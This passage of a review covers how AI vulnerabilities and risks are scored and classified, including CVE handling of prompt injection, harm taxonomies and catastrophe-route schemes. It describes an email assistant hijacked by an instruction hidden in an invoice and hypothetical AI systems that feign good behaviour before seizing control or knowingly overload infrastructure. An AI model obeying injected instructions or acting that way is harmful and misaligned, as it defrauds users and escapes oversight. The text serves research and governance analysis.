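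Attacks that work only some of the time are hard to score consistently. FIRST sets attack complexity to "low" if an attacker can expect repeatable success. Suppose a hidden instruction works on 30% of attempts. An attacker who sends ten emails has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent, so "low" seems right. But if the first failure alerts the firm, the attacker may get only one attempt, and another analyst could reasonably choose "high". That change alone would lower Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 7.5.

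Fixes are easiest to confirm in the software around a model. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* lists flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, with the version that fixes each one. Retraining a model doesn't give the same assurance. If it cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 20% to 1%, someone who can make 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Testing can't prove that the weakness is gone either, because after 300 failed attempts a tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1%, and only for the wordings tested.

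A vendor can instead limit what the model can do, for example by refusing to load images from addresses the model writes. This may stop an attack without changing the model, but it leaves other routes of attack open. In October 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-59252, another information leak in Copilot. According to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), it has the same title and CVSS inputs as EchoLeak. The two flaws may have different causes, but the public descriptions are too short for an outsider to tell.

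### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

The CVE Program, as quoted by the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the computational logic of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. EchoLeak qualifies because it leaks confidential data. It is less clear whether the definition covers a chatbot that a user persuades to explain how to make a nerve agent, or a model that treats one nationality worse than another.

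The chip maker NVIDIA, which also publishes models, argues that CVE numbers should generally go to applications and frameworks rather than to models. It would allow a number for faulty software around a model, but treats tampered model files and poisoned datasets as supply-chain security problems. It regards bias, memorised training data and susceptibility to hostile inputs as statistical properties of a model, and expects the designers of each application to allow for them. On this view, the vendor of the email assistant is responsible for the vulnerability behind the invoice attack, because it let the model open files and send mail.

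The CVE Program's working group on AI leans towards the same view. According to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the group emphasised that most problems arise in applications, and its draft playbook is meant to clarify when flaws such as prompt injection should get a CVE number.

A CVE number is meant to prompt somebody to act. A vendor can quickly cut an AI assistant's permissions, but nobody can yet make a language model immune to manipulation. If susceptibility to manipulation had its own CVE number, nearly every model would have a permanently open vulnerability, and security teams would learn to ignore it.

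Safety researchers start from the harm. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent endangers people other than its users, even if it leaks no private data and keeps running normally. The application may be little more than a text box, so its designer has few permissions to remove. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the term "flaws", which covers safety problems and other undesirable effects as well as security problems. Its definition, like CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, includes violations of unwritten policies.

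The two sides disagree more about what a list of vulnerabilities is for than about how models behave. A narrow CVE list seems right for people who install patches, but it leaves jailbreaks and biased outputs without a shared name unless another system records them. According to the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024), CVE rules apply to any technology, including AI, and the organisations that assign numbers must sometimes use their discretion in borderline cases. Two of them could therefore treat the same jailbreak differently. At a meeting in December 2024, a board member wanted guidelines for AI urgently, in case outside organisations set the boundaries inconsistently (CVE Program, 2024).

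### New catalogues, scores and channels

MITRE has extended CWE rather than replacing it. A working group reviews proposals for AI entries, and prompt injection has its own code, CWE-1427. CWE 5.0 added new examples to that entry on 28 October 2026. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, counts only 29 vulnerabilities that cite the code, while NIST added details to nearly 42,000 CVE records of all kinds in 2025 alone. This count doesn't measure how common prompt injection is, because vendors may file it under other codes, as Microsoft did, or never publish it. Maugeri had to build a system of AI agents to find AI-related flaws in the CVE list (*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, 2025).

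The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open project of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, accepts a wider range of problems. Its main categories are security, ethics and performance, and it also records the stage of development each problem belongs to. One report concerns a small model that rates text as positive or negative. The model's rating of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" varied with the country. AVID files this under bias, although nobody attacked the model and no data leaked.

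AVID has the scope that safety researchers want, but few entries. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, two of them from 2025. They take the recent reports as a sign that the project is still active. With so few entries, a model's absence from AVID is almost no evidence that the model is safe.

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), an OWASP project, rates the severity of flaws. Its 2025 draft scores an agent from 0 to 10 for features such as independence, access to tools, memory and unpredictability, then averages the result with the CVSS score. This accounts for permissions that CVSS overlooks, but it can make a flaw look less serious than it does under CVSS, even though the agent's tools may be what makes it dangerous. For example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.3 in an agent that scores 5 for its features gets 7.15, before an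 adjustment for known attacks. The EchoLeak record still has no AIVSS score.

Some developers use their own scales, each suited to the developer's main concern. Microsoft rates injections by what an attacker can reach. Its highest rating goes to those that can take another user's data without any action by that user, and lower ratings go to those that only change an answer. Anthropic bases its reward on how many refusals an attacker can defeat, and in 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on many forbidden questions. A top rating from one developer therefore has no equivalent on the other's scale.

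Longpre and colleagues focus more on getting reports to the people who can act on them. They propose a standard form for reporting flaws, and programmes in which developers accept reports about safety as well as security and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. They also propose a shared centre that would pass reports to every affected developer. This would help most with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, because a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed.

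The CVE Program recently gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models discover in certain software, as Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* reports. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which lasts six months, a person must validate each finding, and the company must notify the supplier before publishing it. The pilot may add many records about ordinary software without clarifying how to record a jailbreak.

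Independent scoring has declined because the number of records has grown. NIST (2026) announced in April that CVE submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025. It no longer adds details to every record, and it no longer routinely publishes its own score when the organisation that assigned the CVE number has supplied one. If Microsoft reported EchoLeak today, its score of 9.3 would probably be the only official one unless somebody asked NIST for another.

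## How are harms to people and society sorted?

Researchers who classify harms start from the damage, whether it comes from an attack, a mistake or a system that works as its designers intended. This approach differs from CVSS scores, which leave out threats to life, and from NIST's attack taxonomy, which leaves out failures without an attacker.

Taxonomies of harm differ in what they classify. Suppose the accounting firm's email assistant gives vaguer answers to clients who write in poor English, and one of them misses a tax deadline and is fined. An analyst could record what the assistant wrote, who lost out, or which rule the firm broke, and each choice would lead to a different list.

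### Four starting points

Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind took the first approach in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022). They mostly classify what a model writes and what people then do with it. They sort risks into six areas: discrimination and hate speech, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from treating a machine like a person, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. They also mark each risk as observed or anticipated. In 2022 they listed help with writing malicious code as anticipated, and worse performance for some languages and social groups, which fits the vague answers, as already observed.

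*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023), by Renee Shelby and colleagues, starts from the people harmed. Representational harms demean a group, for example through stereotypes. Allocative harms deprive people of money or opportunities, such as a mortgage. Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some people, who then have to put in more effort or give up using it. Interpersonal harms damage relations between people, as when an abuser uses technology to stalk a partner. Social system harms affect whole communities or institutions. The vague answer the client gets is a quality-of-service harm, and the fine he pays is an allocative harm.

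Yi Zeng and colleagues built AIR 2024 from eight government policies and 16 company policies. Each entry is something that a law or a company's rules forbid or restrict. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) counts 314 risk types in AIR 2024. The vague answers belong there only if some rule protects the client, such as a ban on discrimination by nationality. AIR 2024 is useful to a company that wants to know what it must prevent, but it probably omits harms that nobody has yet regulated.

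NIST's generative AI profile (2024) lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, which means stating falsehoods with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, which includes relying on a system too much
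- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, which concerns parts and data from other suppliers

NIST classifies the risks that an organisation has to manage, wherever they arise. Some of its twelve risks are therefore kinds of output, while others concern users or suppliers. The client's case probably falls under harmful bias, along with many cases that Shelby and colleagues would put in different categories.

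| Scheme | Unit | Where the vague answers go |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Mostly the model's output and its use | Lower performance for some languages and groups |
| Shelby and colleagues | Harm to a person or group | Quality-of-service harm, then allocative harm |
| AIR 2024 | A legal or company rule | Discrimination, if a rule covers it |
| NIST's profile | A risk to be managed | Harmful bias or homogenisation |

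### Building the MIT repository

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), a group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), have tried to bring such schemes together in *The AI Risk Repository*. They complain that people use one word for different risks and different words for the same risk. For example, an author who writes about "privacy" may worry that a model will repeat personal details from its training data, or that a government will use AI to watch its citizens.

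In April 2024 they searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint collections for documents about frameworks or taxonomies of AI risk. Adding references they traced and early suggestions from experts brought the total to 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learns from each decision and moves the most promising records to the front of the queue. One condition for stopping was that four key papers they already knew had appeared. The fourth was still thousands of places down the queue, so they switched to another model, and the paper appeared within two records. They screened 7,945 of the 17,288 records, read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

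Only 21 of the 43 documents came from the database search. Another 13 came from tracing references, and nine came from experts. A keyword search alone would have missed more than half of them, so the collection probably still has gaps. By December 2025, experts and members of the public had recommended 122 more documents. The team accepted 31, bringing the total to 74.

The team accepted only documents in English and excluded those about a single sector or a single kind of risk. The 74 documents therefore include NIST's generative AI profile but not NIST's taxonomy of attacks. The repository leaves out most of the large specialist literatures on security and bias.

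Five team members copied each category and subcategory of risk into a database, in its author's words and with a page number. The first version had 777 risks from 43 documents, and the version published in March 2026 has 1,725 from 74. The number of different dangers is smaller, because a broad category and its subcategories each get an entry, and the same danger gets a new entry for every document that lists it. For example, the database includes three schemes by Weidinger and colleagues, and Slattery and colleagues describe some of the risks in them as near-identical.

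The growth in the number of risks also depends on how finely each author divides the subject, so a larger total does not mean that AI has become more dangerous. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), nine documents added in April 2025 contributed about 600 risks, while nine added that December contributed about 200.

### Fitting a scheme to the entries

Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries by best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers sort their material with an existing scheme, look for themes in whatever does not fit, and revise the scheme, repeating these steps until it covers all the relevant material. The team needed two schemes because some authors had classified the causes of risks and others the results.

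The coders began their classification of causes with Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It combines two stages, before and after deployment, with four causes: deliberate action, mistakes, the environment, and the AI acting independently. This gives eight paths to a dangerous system. The coders found "cause" too broad, since intent and timing also seemed to be causes, so they replaced it with "actor" and treated intent separately. They changed "actor" to "entity" after an expert objected that people kill with guns, but guns are not actors. They also merged the rarer values, including the aliens that one document mentions, into "other".

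To sort risks by their results, the team started with the six areas of Weidinger and colleagues as domains. One team member coded 100 risks and found that many fit none of them, especially failures of AI systems themselves, security flaws and competition between developers. The team then added a seventh domain and several subdomains. After coding another 100 risks, they added the welfare of AI systems. After coding the remaining 577, they separated systems that pursue their own goals from systems with dangerous capabilities, since a model can be very persuasive without having its own goals. This made 23 subdomains, and the team later added a 24th for risks from several AI systems interacting.

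The method is quick and produces a coherent scheme, but the starting point influences the result. The seventh domain, which the team added for material that did not fit, now holds more of the coded risks than any other. It covers systems that are unreliable, that nobody can explain or that resist human control, as well as the possible suffering of AI. If the team had started from a scheme about AI safety, it might have split these risks into several domains and put discrimination and misinformation together in one.

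### The causal taxonomy

The causal taxonomy has three facets.

| Facet | Question for the coder | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the risk? | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent | Is the harm an expected outcome of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | Does the risk occur before or after deployment? | After 62%, before 13%, other 25% |

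"Other" covers risks that fit both of a facet's main values and risks that were described unclearly. Under entity, it also covers harm from interactions between people and AI systems. Three facets with three values each give 27 combinations, but two of these combinations account for about a third of the risks. In 18% of the risks, a person intentionally causes harm after deployment, and in 14%, an AI system does so unintentionally.

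The coders recorded each risk as its author presented it and tried not to interpret it. The shares therefore depend on how authors worded each risk as well as on what they believed. The same leak could be described as "models may leak medical records", with an AI system as the cause, or as "companies may train models on medical records", with people as the cause. Authors blame AI in 60% of the entries on compromised privacy and people in 26%.

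Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use training to address the risks that authors attribute to people, and technical standards to address those attributed to AI. That seems too simple for the medical records, because a technical standard for what goes into training data would address a risk that many authors attribute to AI, but people would have to follow the standard.

### The domain taxonomy

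The percentage after each subdomain is the share of documents that mention it.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation 63%; toxic content 33%; unequal performance across groups 16% | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Compromised privacy 56%; security vulnerabilities and attacks 34% | 13% | 67% |
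| Misinformation | False or misleading information 37%; polluted information ecosystem 16% | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm 60%; disinformation, surveillance and influence 51%; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation 37% | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | Loss of human agency 34%; overreliance and unsafe use 33% | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Inequality and worse jobs 44%; concentrated power 41%; environmental harm 38%; devalued human effort 32%; governance failure 27%; competitive dynamics 21% | 19% | 77% |
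| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Lack of capability or robustness 56%; AI pursuing its own goals 49%; lack of transparency 30%; dangerous capabilities 26%; multi-agent risks 7%; AI welfare and rights 3% | 26% | 78% |

No document covers all 24 subdomains. The median document covers eight, and the broadest covers 20. Slattery and colleagues found 13 in the 2022 scheme by Weidinger and colleagues, 11 in AIR 2024, and ten each in NIST's profile and the scheme by Shelby and colleagues. AIR 2024 covers none of the subdomains on AI system safety, which is unsurprising because its list is drawn from rules, and rules mostly prohibit actions by people and companies.

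The table's two measures can rank subjects differently. Multi-agent risks make up 3% of all coded risks and competitive dynamics 1%, but three times as many documents mention competitive dynamics. One of the few documents on multi-agent risks covers only that subject, and a single long list can raise a subject's share of coded risks. The share of documents is less sensitive to long lists, but it gives a passing mention the same weight as a detailed discussion.

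Neither measure shows how common or how grave a risk is. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm are mentioned in 60% of the documents and environmental harm in 38%, even though data centres use electricity whenever a model runs and mass harm from an AI-designed weapon may never happen. AI welfare appears in two documents, which shows that few writers of general risk lists have considered it, but not whether an AI system can suffer. Slattery and colleagues did not record likelihood or severity, and researchers have since asked experts to rate the 24 subdomains.

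The choice of documents also affects how common each type of harm appears in a collection. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 from AI safety research. It found that the ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers mainly tried to anticipate risks from AI capabilities. Both fields were concerned about transparency and weak governance. A language model used as a judge classed 95.4% of the papers as not engaging with the tensions between the fields, though many of them may have had no reason to mention the other field. Because the fields emphasise different harms, a collection with more documents from ethics conferences would probably show a larger share for discrimination and a smaller one for AI systems that pursue their own goals, even if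 the harms themselves were unchanged.

### Coding two cases

Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot to write a letter in the style of one of the accounting firm's clients. The letter tells the firm to pay the client's tax refund into a new bank account.

1. The fraudster decided to do this, so the entity is human.
2. Getting the money is the outcome he expected, so the intent is intentional.
3. Slattery and colleagues count a system as deployed once end users, and not only its developers, are using it. The public already uses the chatbot, so the timing is after deployment.
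4. He uses AI to cheat somebody, which places the case under malicious actors and misuse. The subdomain on fraud includes impersonating someone for money.

Most coders would probably agree on all four answers. In the repository, 77% of the entries in this subdomain are both human and intentional.

Suppose a stranger hides an instruction in an invoice. The email assistant follows it and tells every client, in the firm's name, to pay their fees into the stranger's account.

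1. The stranger planned the fraud but the assistant sent the messages. The entity depends on how the author of the entry puts it. "Criminals may hijack email assistants" is human, and "email assistants may send fraudulent messages" is AI. If the author stresses how the two interact, the answer is "other".
2. The fraud is an expected outcome for the stranger, which makes it intentional. A coder who has chosen AI as the entity would have more reason to choose unintentional or other, because the assistant was not trying to defraud anyone.
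3. The firm is already using the assistant, so the timing is again after deployment.
4. The stranger exploited a vulnerability, which belongs under privacy and security. He also impersonated the firm for money, which belongs under malicious actors and misuse.

Slattery and colleagues accept that a risk can span several domains, but they place each one only in the domain and subdomain they consider most relevant, and they give no further rule for ties. A security engineer would probably classify an incident by the vulnerability, because she can repair it, while a bank's fraud team would classify it by the fraud. Neither would be wrong, and a firm could record both in its own register as long as it gives the incident an ID number and counts it once.

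Placing each entry in a single category can hide part of what it covers. NIST's "information security" risk covers both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems. The repository lists nothing from NIST's profile under security vulnerabilities and attacks, presumably because the coders placed that entry under cyberattacks. Anyone using the repository to find documents that discuss attacks on AI systems would miss NIST's.

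One person coded each entry and discussed doubtful ones with the team. The team has not formally tested whether outsiders would choose the same categories, although other researchers have used the taxonomies to code real incidents.

### Categories that software can read

The published paper numbers weapons 4.2 and fraud 4.3, but the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, reverses these numbers. A reader will understand from the names, but a program that combined two companies' records by number could mix fraud cases with weapons cases.

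An ontology avoids this kind of error by giving each concept a permanent identifier, and it defines the possible relations between concepts in a form that software can process. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, describe two ontologies that they built from the AI Act and international standards. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 general concepts, such as "AI system", "risk source" and "risk control", and 61 relations between them. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 more specific terms, including 118 purposes for using AI and 44 risk sources. The MIT taxonomies are available as spreadsheets, which a program can search for words but which do not define relations between concepts in this way.

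Golpayegani and colleagues illustrate the idea with a hypothetical tool that watches students through their webcams during exams. They describe it in short statements. The tool is used in education, its purpose is to detect prohibited behaviour during tests, and its subjects are students. One risk is that it may be less accurate for people with darker skin, and the control for that risk is bias testing. A program can compare a system's domain, purpose, capability, users and subjects with the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which would very likely include the exam tool.

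The same check could help the accounting firm if it began using its email assistant to rank job applicants. Someone would change the stated purpose from answering mail to recruitment, and the program could then warn the firm that the use is probably high-risk, even though the model and the software hadn't changed. Other programs can use the statements to fill in the technical documents that the Act requires, so staff don't have to copy the same facts into each one.

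AIRO also separates consequences from impacts, both of which are often called "harm". A consequence is the direct outcome of a risk and affects somebody's objectives, while an impact is the consequence's effect on individuals, groups, society or the environment. If the tax file with the former wife's address leaks, the firm's loss of confidential data is the consequence and the danger to her is an impact. Golpayegani and colleagues made this distinction to bridge the gap between the ISO standards and the AI Act. Because each has its own entry, a firm can't satisfy the program by listing only its own losses.

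The software still depends on how people describe their AI system. If the firm described the ranking of applicants as "answering mail", the check would find nothing. Golpayegani and colleagues tested the ontologies on only three cases: the exam tool, Uber's identity checks on drivers, and a Spanish police system that estimates whether a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. They found 121 works that cite their earlier papers on AIRO and VAIR, mostly as background or related work. Twenty-two of these works reused AIRO and eight reused VAIR.

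Permanent identifiers also allow schemes to be linked. The auditing firm Eticas, for example, links leaks of personal data in its own taxonomy to seven outside frameworks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the leak an exact match for a category in AIR 2024 and for MIT's subdomain on privacy, and a close match for "data privacy" in NIST's profile. They illustrate the links with published test results for an early version of GPT-4. Testers gave the model email addresses, then tried to make it reveal them. It did so in none of the trials at first, in 51% after seeing one example of such a disclosure, and in 84% after seeing three. The links let an auditor report this result under all seven frameworks without repeating the test.

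The links are judgements too, and Eticas sells audits that rely on them. Calling the match with MIT's subdomain "exact" seems too strong, because the subdomain also covers systems that correctly infer private facts they were never given. An assistant that never reveals an email address might still work out from a client's invoices that she is pregnant. If an auditor reported that the disclosure test covered the whole subdomain, the firm could believe its assistant had been tested for such inferences too.

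## How are routes to catastrophe classified?

Researchers who classify catastrophes mostly classify the routes by which one might come about, because nobody can safely provoke an economic collapse or human extinction to measure the risk. An auditor can do this for smaller failures, for example by provoking an assistant to reveal email addresses and counting how often it does. Researchers disagree about which feature of a route matters most, such as its cause, who is accountable, or how fast the damage builds up.

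### Cause and timing

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives examples of each of its eight pathways. Slattery and colleagues later developed their causal taxonomy from these pathways.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A military builds a robot soldier | A hacker reverses a medical system's goal, so that it tries to maximise cancer cases |
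| By mistake | Designers give a system goals that conflict with human values | A system misinterprets a spoken command |
| Environment | Researchers obtain a complete AI program from a signal from space | A cosmic ray changes a single bit in the hardware |
| Independently | A system that improves itself starts to pursue its own goals | A system behaves well for years while it waits for a chance to take over |

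Yampolskiy considers deliberate design the most dangerous cause, because someone who wants a harmful system can build every other kind of flaw into it. He adds that sceptics can dismiss a feared side effect by saying it may never appear in a real system, but can't say this about a system built to kill. This only partly answers the sceptics, because it shows that such a system is possible, but not how many people would build one or whether they would have the means.

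The grid doesn't show how likely each route is. It gives cosmic rays and hackers equal space, although Yampolskiy calls the cosmic ray route highly unlikely. He also accepts that most problems could go in several cells, and that the stages before and after deployment blur when a system keeps modifying itself. Regular updates can also blur them. If the vendor of the accounting firm's email assistant updates it every month, a fault introduced in the March update arises after one version is deployed and before the next one is.

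### Accountability

Critch and Russell (2023) object in *TASRA* that Yampolskiy assumes that a system's creators have a single intention. If several companies build systems for different purposes and the harm comes from how these systems interact, there may be no shared purpose or mistake to record. Yampolskiy says that a group of AI systems may be dangerous even if each one is safe, but he puts this under systems that become dangerous independently rather than in a separate category.

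Critch and Russell classify harms by who was accountable. They cover only harms to a whole society, including harms to individuals that are sufficiently widespread. They borrow the logic of fault trees, in which engineers put a failure at the top and try to make the branches below it cover every way it could occur. Their tree has five questions:

1. Is there a unified group, such as a company or an army, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
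2. If there is, did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. If they did, did they expect the technology to pose a substantial risk? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. If they did, did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference.
5. If they did, were they mainly state actors? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponisation. If they were, it is Type 6, state weaponisation.

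Short stories illustrate most of the types. In a Type 2 story, more than half of people in their twenties use a free advice chatbot. It often tells them to distance themselves from whatever is causing them stress, and whole groups of friends leave their jobs or colleges together. In a Type 3 story, an email helper learns that people accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous about giving offence. A large part of the population gradually becomes anxious and distrustful, which the company behind it never intended.

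Critch and Russell call the tree exhaustive. Because it uses yes-or-no questions, each harm reaches exactly one of the six types, as long as every question has a definite answer. But they point out that sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would be just as exhaustive.

The tree's questions are hard to answer because "major", "substantial" and "primarily accountable" are matters of degree. If one company trains a model and another builds it into an email assistant, someone also has to decide whether the two form a unified group. If they do not, the case falls under Type 1, a residual category that Critch and Russell describe as a hedge in case the other five types miss something. Type 1 therefore serves partly the same purpose as the "other" category in Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios.

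Misuse is harder to classify. The questions are about a system's creators, so if a terrorist uses a well-meaning company's model, the harm should be Type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what the company expected. Yet Critch and Russell discuss such cases under Type 5, giving the example of someone who repurposes delivery software to fly drones carrying explosives. This fits the tree only if whoever repurposes a system counts as its creator. The names of the types can also mislead. If a private security company lawfully builds an AI system to injure intruders, the harm falls under the criminal type because the company is not a state actor. The tree covers every harm, but someone who chose a remedy by the type's name alone might call for a police investigation of a company that had broken no law.

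### Sources of catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) identifies places to intervene by naming four sources of risk and suggesting different measures for each.

| Source | Route to catastrophe | Suggested measures |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause mass harm, for example by designing a pathogen | Better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
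| AI race | Competition pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems or give up control to them | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organisational risks | A developer with a weak safety culture has an accident, such as leaking a dangerous model | Audits, several layers of defence, strong information security |
| Rogue AIs | People lose control of systems more intelligent than they are | Research into how to keep AI controllable |

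Hendrycks and colleagues classify the causes of catastrophe as intentional, environmental (or structural), accidental and internal, which nearly matches Yampolskiy's list. The main difference is that Yampolskiy's environmental causes are cosmic rays and signals from space, while theirs is competition, which affects developers every day.

Their main example of malicious use is a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-discovery AI system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the system proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. The experiment shows that a useful system may need only a small change to produce harmful designs. It doesn't show that anyone could make, store or spread the chemicals, which are separate steps with their own difficulties.

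Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that the least cautious group may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose 30 research groups each have a model that would help people make biological weapons, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, there is a 79% chance that at least one publishes, so persuading most of the groups to be careful would not be enough.

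One catastrophe can involve several sources. For example, a company racing a rival might cut its security budget, allowing thieves to steal a model and pass it to a terrorist group. This overlap makes it harder to count catastrophes by source, but it matters less for prevention, because better security could stop this chain even if the race continued and the terrorists still wanted the model.

### Intent

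Analysts have long divided AI dangers into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) add a third category, structure, meaning the incentives and relationships within which people build and use AI. They point out that some dangers, such as AI's possible effects on nuclear deterrence, do not fit the older division well. For example, Liu and colleagues describe the danger that AI could expose two rivals' hidden nuclear forces. The systems would be working as designed and neither government would need to want a war, but each would have more reason to strike first.

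The boundaries between these categories are uncertain. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* took its author to mean that catastrophes caused by negligence are neither accidents nor misuse. Rohin Shah, who later led a safety paper at the AI developer Google DeepMind, answered that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Another forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, notes that structural risks can overlap with accidents and misuse, and warns that the category has vague boundaries if it covers risks in which structural causes are especially important. Nearly every company has competitors, so an analyst could call almost any corporate accident structural.

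The DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, uses four areas, chosen so that the dangers in each call for similar defences:

- **Misuse:** a user instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the AI system causes harm without knowing that it will.
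- **Structural risks:** harm arises among many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues propose to counter misuse by restricting and monitoring access to dangerous capabilities. They propose to counter misalignment through better training and, in case that fails, by treating the AI system like an employee the company doesn't trust. They leave out mistakes and structural risks because they expect ordinary safety engineering to handle most mistakes and think structural risks often need new norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone. These limits are sensible for a company's technical plan, but a government that adopted the plan would have no policy for two of the four areas.

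To distinguish a mistake from misalignment, an investigator has to establish what the AI system knew. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line. This is a mistake if the agent was unaware that the line needed maintenance, but misalignment if it had read the maintenance report and overloaded the line anyway to meet a target. The evidence may not show which it was, particularly since Shah and colleagues extend "knowing" to cover biases that a model has learned as a kind of instinct.

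They say that their areas can overlap and do not cover every risk. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy it out of the developer's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse. The areas do not cover a state that builds an AI weapon and uses it as planned, because the user does not go against the developer's intent and the system makes no mistake. Critch and Russell would put this case under Type 6.

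The International AI Safety Report 2026, which independent experts wrote for governments, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Systemic" has its general meaning here, not the AI Act's. Malfunctions include both unreliable systems and loss of control, so readers can classify a failure without deciding what the system knew. This grouping suits a report for the public better than an engineer, who would need different defences against an agent that makes mistakes and a hostile one.

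### Speed

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could end or permanently cripple civilisation. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and usually has a single cause. In a well-known thought experiment, someone tells a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes control of more and more resources, and kills people because they might switch it off. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses after an event it could once have survived.

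Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a story set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals have learned to break into household devices and use them for larger attacks. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people don't believe official announcements, and governments are too busy with unrest at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

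Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is much more closely connected. The example given is COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread, but weaker evidence that the damage could be permanent, because most economies recovered.

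Critics may also object that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is real, and that regulators can use a model that includes it to decide what to monitor. But she does not say where the critical thresholds lie. Until somebody can estimate them, a regulator may see trust and employment falling without knowing whether collapse is near.

The distinction affects how people think about present harms. Researchers often treat surveillance, misinformation and discrimination as social problems, separate from existential risk. If Kasirzadeh is right, some of these problems are early stages of an existential risk, and working on them reduces that risk.

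### What gives way

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin and colleagues, 2018) covers catastrophes of every kind, with or without AI. It classifies each scenario by the critical system it damages, the way the damage spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. Critical systems are the things people need to survive. If a large asteroid strikes, for example, dust spreads through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight. The critical system damaged is the global food supply, and the catastrophe happens only if people can't find another way to feed themselves.

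This resembles the view of Liu and colleagues that a disaster depends on the condition of whatever is hit. It also highlights weaknesses that several scenarios share. For example, food reserves would help both after an asteroid strike and if a failure of AI systems stopped deliveries to shops.

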